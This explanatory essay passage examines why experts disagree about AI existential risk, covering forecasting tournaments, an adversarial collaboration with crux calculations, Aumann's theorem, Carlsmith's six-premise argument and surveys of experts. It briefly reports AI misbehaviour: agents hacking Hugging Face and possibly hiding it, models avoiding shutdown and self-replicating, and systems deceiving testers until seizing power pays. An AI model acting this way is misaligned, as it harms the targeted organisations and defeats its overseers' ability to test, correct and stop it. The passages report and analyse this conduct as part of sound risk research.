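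In 2014 Soares hoped that people could sit in a room until they agreed. By about 2017 he had concluded that this doesn't happen, even after weeks together. He considers Christiano one of the field's most impressive researchers, so he didn't blame the failure on Christiano's ability. He still thinks arguments are useful, but mainly for bystanders, and that people with settled views sometimes shift slightly.

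Some readers were surprised that Soares had spent so few hours on such an important question. Others wanted to see conversations that explicitly followed the double-crux steps. His experience is therefore good evidence that talking for a long time is not enough, but weaker evidence against double crux.

Some of the conversations led to published writing. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger (2022) opened a public discussion at the end of a series of written exchanges, including one between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Karnofsky later wrote up a conversation with Soares, trying to state Soares's view fairly and marking possible cruxes.

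### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and discussed them in teams. They could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

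The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds about any of the risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups often agreed about the near future, and even where they differed, the gap could be modest. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, both later than it happened.

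There are several reasons to think the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. He also said his team-mates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before. The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study.

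### Eight weeks of paid argument

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people with opposing views design and carry out together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term. Usually each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the institute's attempt to do this for AI. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

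The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. In April and May 2023, both groups read, wrote forecasts, argued on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The institute paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

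The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as human extinction, or at least a million years with either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. A takeover that left most people alive, which Christiano considers possible, would not normally count.

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
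|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned group moved a little and the sceptics hardly at all. The sceptics' mean even fell while their median rose.

Much of the change in estimates had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how politicians and the public had responded to AI since the recent release of GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived, a fifth had come to expect a takeover instead of a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

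Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap:

1. The groups had not engaged enough, or did not understand each other.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They disagreed about more fundamental matters than AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, each participant wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Both groups reported, for instance, that sceptics think it is very hard to kill everyone, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The clearest difference was over the argument that even an unlikely disaster calls for great caution. The sceptics listed it among the best arguments for concern, but the concerned participants rarely mentioned it, presumably because they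 did not think the disaster was unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first explanation, which seems right. But three of the 11 concerned participants still said that the sceptics had misunderstood them, and one sceptic said the same of the concerned group. The study also made a more thorough attempt to inform the sceptics than to inform the concerned group. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk.

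### How much a crux is worth

To test the second explanation, the participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The researchers chose the most promising ones. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. From these estimates, the researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe that each person should expect if the answer was no.

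One of the report's examples is a participant who thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe. She finds a question that has a 20% chance of coming out yes. If it does, she will go down to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will go up to 29.7%. Her average future credence is

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The average has to equal her present credence. If it came to 22%, she would expect to be less worried once she knew the answer, so she should lower her credence to 22% now. She can therefore know in advance how far a crux is likely to move her, but not in which direction.

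Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by its value of information, which is how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove. The standard measure of uncertainty about a claim with probability p, which reproduces their figures, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when the odds are even and 0 when the person is certain. The value of a crux is then

H(credence now) − [P(yes) × H(credence if yes) + P(no) × H(credence if no)]

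In the example, H is 0.811 now. It would fall to 0.335 if the answer is yes and rise to 0.878 if it is no. The weighted average of those two values is 0.769, so learning the answer to the crux would reduce H by 0.042 on average. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce H from 0.811 to zero, so the crux is about 5% as informative.

That was typical of the best questions in the study. For each person's own most informative question, the median value was 5.3% of the oracle's in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

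For each group as a whole, the most informative question that would have an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would halve their estimates. Both groups were probably reasoning that if someone they trusted changed their mind, that person had probably seen something that would convince them too, rather than planning to follow the crowd. But the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all if the alignment researchers had halved theirs, so the two groups also disagreed about whose judgment to trust.

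Learning the answers to several popular questions would not have changed the median person's forecast of catastrophe in either group. These included whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI before release. AI's progress in mathematics wasn't much of a crux either. The median concerned participant gave AI only a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic 20%, but AI has since proved several famous conjectures. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's median was lower if AI solved them, at 20% instead of about 24%.

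### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to one person without bringing two people's views closer. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each question should reduce the disagreement between every sceptic and every concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs.

The best question was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". It was the best shared crux for 49 of the pairs, while the runner-up was best for only seven. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is relevant but could not settle the question alone, because an evaluator has to find all three abilities.

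Rosenberg and colleagues work through the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that the evaluator would find these abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Combining their odds gives about 22%. They should therefore expect a gap of 21.7 points (0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2), only one point less than now. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a slightly larger reduction of 5.35%.

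If the evaluator finds the abilities, the gap grows, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake barely does. If the evaluator finds nothing, the gap shrinks, but only because Yael's estimate falls by 3.5 points. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a discovery of the abilities, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave that discovery only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants would even have found the discovery reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

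Good shared cruxes are also rare for a mathematical reason. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of a yes, their expected gap would not have shrunk, because each person's average future credence equals their present one. To bring people together, a question needs to be one where they disagree about the likely answer but agree about what each answer would imply.

The report describes an ideal case. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They will therefore almost completely agree in 2030, whether or not the growth has happened.

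When the researchers asked the real participants a similar question, about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, half of this came true. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the sceptical group, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control AI. On average, learning the answer would push the two groups further apart.

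The sceptics' low starting point also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. 2030 is also early in a period that runs to 2100. Better questions may exist, but the Forecasting Research Institute points out that probably no single question would settle a disagreement this large, because if one did, the two sides would already disagree less.

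So the second explanation accounts for only a little of the gap, at least when each question is considered separately. The researchers did not ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which could matter much more.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

The groups were much closer about what AI would be able to do in the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the researchers asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among concerned participants. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

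The sceptics expected something to slow AI down after it became very capable. Some thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, or that robots would lag behind software. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The researchers then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

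| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns do not add up because each figure is a separate median.)

The totals of 40% and 30% are close, but this question covered a much longer period and included much milder disasters than the earlier one. The totals therefore don't show that the sceptics expect the same catastrophe as the concerned group, only later. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median was still 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics.

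One reader of the institute's summary also found the question about AI displacing humans hard to interpret. The reader couldn't tell whether it covered a world where people defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, or one where people gradually turn themselves into AI. Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

Still, the third explanation has better support than the first two. Many sceptics also considered their own low risk estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

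### Different ideas of what is normal

The fourth explanation is that the groups disagree about how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that people cope, while concerned participants tended to reason from the example of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely alongside something cleverer than they are.

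An estimate of extinction risk can depend heavily on where the reasoning starts. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, and each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the probability of extinction is about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same chances, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Several sceptics reasoned in the first way, and one concerned participant pointed out that many on her side reason in the second. Neither calculation shows which list of requirements is right.

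The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. If researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment, and most people who had thought carefully about it accepted it, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%.

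This explanation fits the participants' comments, but the researchers did not measure worldviews directly. Part of the case for it is that the other explanations did not account for the gap. The difference may also have come from the participants' occupations. Superforecasters habitually ask how often similar things have happened before, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

### How far the results can be trusted

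With 22 participants, one or two unusual people can change a result, and many of the cruxes did not rank reliably above others. Recruitment matters more than sample size. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved many of the concerned participants. Sceptics qualified only if they had given a low forecast and seemed collaborative. The study therefore mostly compared concerned specialists with sceptical generalists, so it does less to explain why specialists such as Hinton and LeCun disagree with each other.

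People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet several lowered theirs during the study because politicians were paying attention. In a quick ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant's estimate would have risen to 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting median. They may have reasoned that such disasters would provoke a strong response, but the change in direction after an hour's thought means these forecasts are not very reliable.

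Very small probabilities need particular care because the format of the question can change the answer greatly. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but one sceptic's forecast of 0.0000001% should not be read as exact.

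Finally, the participants wrote in the spring of 2023, when they had seen GPT-4 but not agents that work for days or hack other companies. The study is good evidence that eight weeks of serious argument did not bring these two groups together, but we can't infer much from it about what the same people would say now.

### Adversarial collaborations in other fields

Scholars on opposite sides rarely convert each other in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Personal conflicts were mostly minor. The projects took more work at the start than ordinary ones, but participants thought the results were of high quality. The projects usually led to a better understanding of the problem rather than a winner. About 34% of participants reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% that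 nobody had, and 41% that it was complicated. One participant explained that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, since the survey covered only people who had finished a project.

Researchers have also started to use AI in adversarial collaborations. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, applied it to a dispute in psychology about how much people from minority groups stand out to observers. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the AI-risk study, is a co-author. AI might well help the concerned and sceptical camps find better cruxes too. But psychologists can test their disagreement with an experiment, while most of the questions from the 2023 study won't have final answers until 2030.

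## How the same evidence leaves careful people apart

After eight weeks of argument, the two groups in the 2023 study still disagreed nearly as much as when they began. A famous theorem seems to imply that this should not happen to rational people.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same priors, the probabilities a person assigns before learning anything in particular. Each then learns something and forms a new probability, called a posterior. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people have to know the two posteriors, each has to know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

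An invented card game shows how this works. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Suppose the card is a 1.

1. Ann knows the card is a 1 or a 2, so she says 50%. Ben knows it is a 1, 2 or 3, so he says 33%.
2. Ben's number tells Ann that the card isn't a 4. She knew that already, so she says 50% again.
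3. Ben now thinks: "If the card were a 3, Ann would have known it was a 3 or a 4, and my number would have ruled out the 4. She would have dropped to zero." She didn't, so the card is a 1 or a 2, and Ben moves to 50%.

They agree, although neither has told the other what they saw.

In the general proof, Ann's estimate of 50% is common knowledge, so she and Ben both know they are in a set of possibilities where she would say 50% whatever she had seen. The claim must therefore have a 50% probability across the whole set. The same reasoning works for Ben's estimate. Because they share a prior, the claim has only one probability across that set, so the two estimates must match.

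If this result applied to AI risk, Soares and Christiano would not have needed 100 hours. They could have exchanged probability estimates, revising them each time, until the estimates stopped changing. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman explains why the result makes philosophers uncomfortable. Scientists often still disagree after exchanging views for decades, as do jurors after debating a verdict through a long trial, and it seems harsh to call them all irrational.

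### Which assumptions fail

People can start with the same prior and still go on disagreeing, though a common response is that their priors must have differed. Lederman shows that Aumann's proof also needs four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It has to be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both revise it by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they learn only true things. Lederman builds small models in which one of these assumptions is slightly weaker, and in each model two people with the same prior disagree even though they know each other's estimates in Aumann's strong sense.

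In the AI dispute, the assumption about Bayes' rule clearly fails. Ben changed his estimate because he trusted Ann to have reasoned correctly from what she saw. LeCun thinks many people in AI safety have an agenda, so he learns little about any evidence they may have when one of them gives a high estimate of the risk.

Many of the estimates aren't common knowledge either. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give any, and Hinton has given several. This can't fully explain the disagreement, since Soares and Christiano must know each other's views about as well as two people can.

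The assumption of a common prior is probably the most important one to fail. The concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 study had different ideas of how the world normally works, and the theorem gives no way to choose between them as starting points. A prior in Aumann's sense includes not only a person's starting credence in a claim but also what they expect to see if the claim is true and if it is false. Two people can therefore start with the same credence, see the same events and immediately disagree.

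### What quiet years show

Suppose Ines and Karl both think there is a 25% chance that the AI systems companies are building are dangerous. Several years then pass without dangerous behaviour. They agree that if the systems were safe, there was a 95% chance of this happening. But Ines thinks a dangerous system would also look safe until it was strong enough to win, while Karl thinks the danger would probably show.

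| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of quiet years if the systems are dangerous | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Chance of quiet years if they are safe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Credence in danger after the quiet years | 24% | 9.5% |
| Credence after a second quiet period, with the same chances | 23% | 3.2% |
| Credence if the first period had brought dangerous behaviour instead | 40% | 82% |

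Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. More evidence of the same kind widens the gap between them at first, from about 14 percentage points after one quiet period to 20 after two. To make progress, they would have to stop discussing the track record and discuss how a dangerous system would behave while it was still weaker than the people around it.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would show clear warning signs before a catastrophe. Carlsmith's 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives reasons on both sides. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system deceives its testers. He adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well long after release, because an open grab for power would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI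 an existential risk?”*, doubts that people will first get a warning in the form of an AI causing a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do that much damage and people could still stop it.

In reality, the years have not been entirely quiet, and people disagree about that too. If the hack of Hugging Face counts as dangerous behaviour, someone like Karl should now be very worried, but LeCun doesn't think it does.

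#### Facts, forecasts and causes on a podcast

If the illustration is broadly right, people on opposite sides should mostly accept the same facts and disagree about what causes what. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) found roughly this on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, where many well-known AI researchers have given long interviews. The study covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. It used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones.

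On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. They then looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
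|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

(Disagreements about definitions make up the rest.)

In one example, they compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what current AI is like. But LeCun expects abilities to arrive gradually, with good AI systems available to contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists tend to see it as a process whose results its makers can't foresee.

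Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. But the study covers only what guests said on one podcast, which may differ from what persuaded them in private, and Koçak and colleagues make no claims about motives. They suggest that research and evidence can narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts. The case of Ines and Karl is less hopeful, because new evidence helps them only once they agree on what it would mean.

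### Small differences over many steps

People can also reach very different conclusions without disagreeing sharply about any one premise. Suppose an argument has six premises, all of which have to hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who gives each premise 50% should give it 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The first result is about 17 times the second, even though the two people differ only between "probably" and "maybe" on each premise.

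Carlsmith's 2021 report has this form. He argued that the following six things might all happen by 2070, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
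4. Some of these systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying his estimates gave about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy meanwhile asked other people to review the report and give their own numbers, and in 2023 it paid Good Judgment to collect estimates from 21 superforecasters. Besides Kokotajlo and Lifland, the reviewers included Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, and the philosopher David Thorstad. The table gives their estimates from that period, and their views may have changed since.

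| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Serious damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
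| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Lifland's overall figure is about six times Carlsmith's, but his estimate for each premise is at most twice Carlsmith's. Their estimates for the first and last premises are the same. If they had looked for one crux, settling it might have closed only part of the gap.

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that such systems would be possible by 2070, but his estimate for the third premise was 400 times lower. In his review, he asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He maintains the objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), where he examines the leading defences of the claim and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the case for danger. A reader who wants to judge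 between Thorstad and Carlsmith can therefore start with instrumental convergence, while the starting point is less clear for Lifland and Carlsmith.

### When multiplying misleads

Some of the more worried reviewers objected to the format itself. Yudkowsky had named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a Facebook post during the 2016 American primaries. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver had listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, given him a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

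Yudkowsky thinks people who estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tend to make three mistakes. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened. They forget there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The first mistake can be very large. Suppose, as another illustration, that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of six premises has a 90% chance of holding, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Each premise on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. But the true chance that all six hold is

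½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

Someone who reasoned correctly would give the first premise 50%, the second 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%, because each premise that held would be evidence that the world was careless, making the next more likely. The later figures look overconfident to anyone who hasn't properly imagined the earlier premises being true.

Soares made a similar complaint about Carlsmith's report. He noted that six stages at 50% each give about 1.5%, while three give 12.5%. For a three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was probably too low. He also wanted people to try breaking survival into steps that all have to go right.

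Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. He warned that people may find it hard to update on earlier premises, and that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding, so their product is a lower bound. His three-premise version also gave about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in six. In reply to Soares, he argued that some claims do require many things to happen, and that multiplying the probabilities is then right. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the AI argument had at least three separate parts: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail.

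Both are right about something. The multiplication is valid if each figure really does assume the earlier steps, so the fault lies in people's estimates and not in the rule. A reader can check for it by comparing a person's product with their direct estimate. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, and he was one of the reviewers worried about the fallacy. If someone's two figures are far apart, at least one of them needs more thought, unless the person can name the other routes that account for the difference. (The superforecasters' medians multiply to only 0.2%, but medians from a group need not multiply to the group's overall median.)

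Carlsmith was also very uncertain about his own estimate. Using low and high values for his premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The gap between his 5% and the superforecasters' 1% is therefore smaller than the range his central estimate covered as his mood changed.

### Motivated reasoning

The explanations so far apply to people who reason honestly. People may also disagree because they believe what suits them or their friends, and look hard for flaws only in arguments they dislike.

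The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to check what they tell us. This theory predicts that people will judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's. Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments, then judged arguments that they thought came from other participants, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so the extra strictness was useful.

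Group loyalty could make this worse, because people who mostly talk to those who agree with them will seldom hear from someone who would judge their arguments more strictly. Carlsmith wrote that the friends and colleagues he most often discussed AI risk with were "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about it, and that he expected this to distort his thinking in ways he could not fully correct.

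The charge of motivated reasoning is easy to make against anyone, though. Yudkowsky wrote in his post that a motivated sceptic would be tempted to list more stages. His extreme example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he would love cryonics to work. Two friends had mostly convinced him that it might, and he became much more sceptical only after doing the calculation.

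Extra scrutiny can be reasonable rather than a sign of bias. Someone who has found fault with a hundred arguments for a conclusion has some reason to doubt the next one. A reader can tell bias from honest disagreement only in cases where the two would lead to different behaviour.

One such case is a prediction made in advance. Karl found the quiet years very reassuring, so by his own numbers he should go from 9.5% to about 60% if the next period brings dangerous behaviour. If it does and he finds a reason to stay near 10%, he was probably not using those numbers. Ines can reasonably treat quiet years as weak evidence of safety, but she breaks Bayes' rule if she becomes more worried both when the systems behave well and when they behave badly. It therefore helps to ask people how each possible result would change their credence before anyone knows the result.

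Another test is to change which side an argument favours without changing its quality. An organiser could show researchers from both camps the methods of a safety experiment without its results and ask them to list the flaws. If they find many more flaws after learning that the result favours the other side, the result is influencing their judgment of the methods.

The reviewers' estimates offer a weaker clue. The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and lower ones for the last three, whereas people who simply wanted a low answer might have lowered all six. Their pattern looks more like a belief that people will build such systems and then cope with them, though it doesn't rule out bias, since one very low estimate is enough to produce a low answer. Kokotajlo gave higher figures than Carlsmith for all six premises, which could reflect bias or a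 single belief that affects most of them, such as his pessimism about how well civilisation would respond.

### Unfamiliarity and two pictures of AI

Some sceptics may not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and how well they knew certain terms. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. 33% knew little or nothing about "the AI alignment problem" beyond the name.

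The experts' beliefs formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters resemble the design and emergence views in the podcast study, though Field found them with a questionnaire.

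Experts who knew the safety terms were more often in the second cluster. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

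Some experts may be less worried about AI risk because they know less about safety research, but the evidence for this is thin. In Field's survey, the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the survey, and they would score high on both knowledge and concern. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied.

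Field also gave each participant a short text to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were not statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a proper education in the subject would do. But the reviewers of Carlsmith's report had all read a long and careful case for concern, and their estimates still ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Thorstad, who gave the lowest, has since written a paper on the concept that most of Field's experts barely knew.

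## Whether the better arguer is more likely to be right

Many readers cannot check the technical claims in the dispute over AI risk. When they watch two researchers argue, and one has an answer for everything while the other gets stuck, they may be too quick to conclude that the first is probably right.

### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little to choose between them. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice in a similar way. One is the argument itself, and the other four, including the experts' interests and track records, come from outside it.

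Experts' arguments are hard for novices to use because they are full of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which belong to the field of expertise and which a novice cannot verify. A novice may be able to check exoteric statements, which lie outside the field, immediately or later.

Some statements are esoteric because of their vocabulary, such as those about "instrumental convergence". Others are esoteric even in plain English. Anyone can understand the claim that today's training would fail to remove a tendency to seek power, but few people can judge whether it is true. But a novice can look up whether OpenAI's agents tried to hide their attack on Hugging Face, or whether a forecast for 2026 came true.

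A novice who can check an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion gains what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. Otherwise, the novice may still gain indirect justification by inferring from how the experts argue which of them knows more, and from that which of them is more likely to be right.

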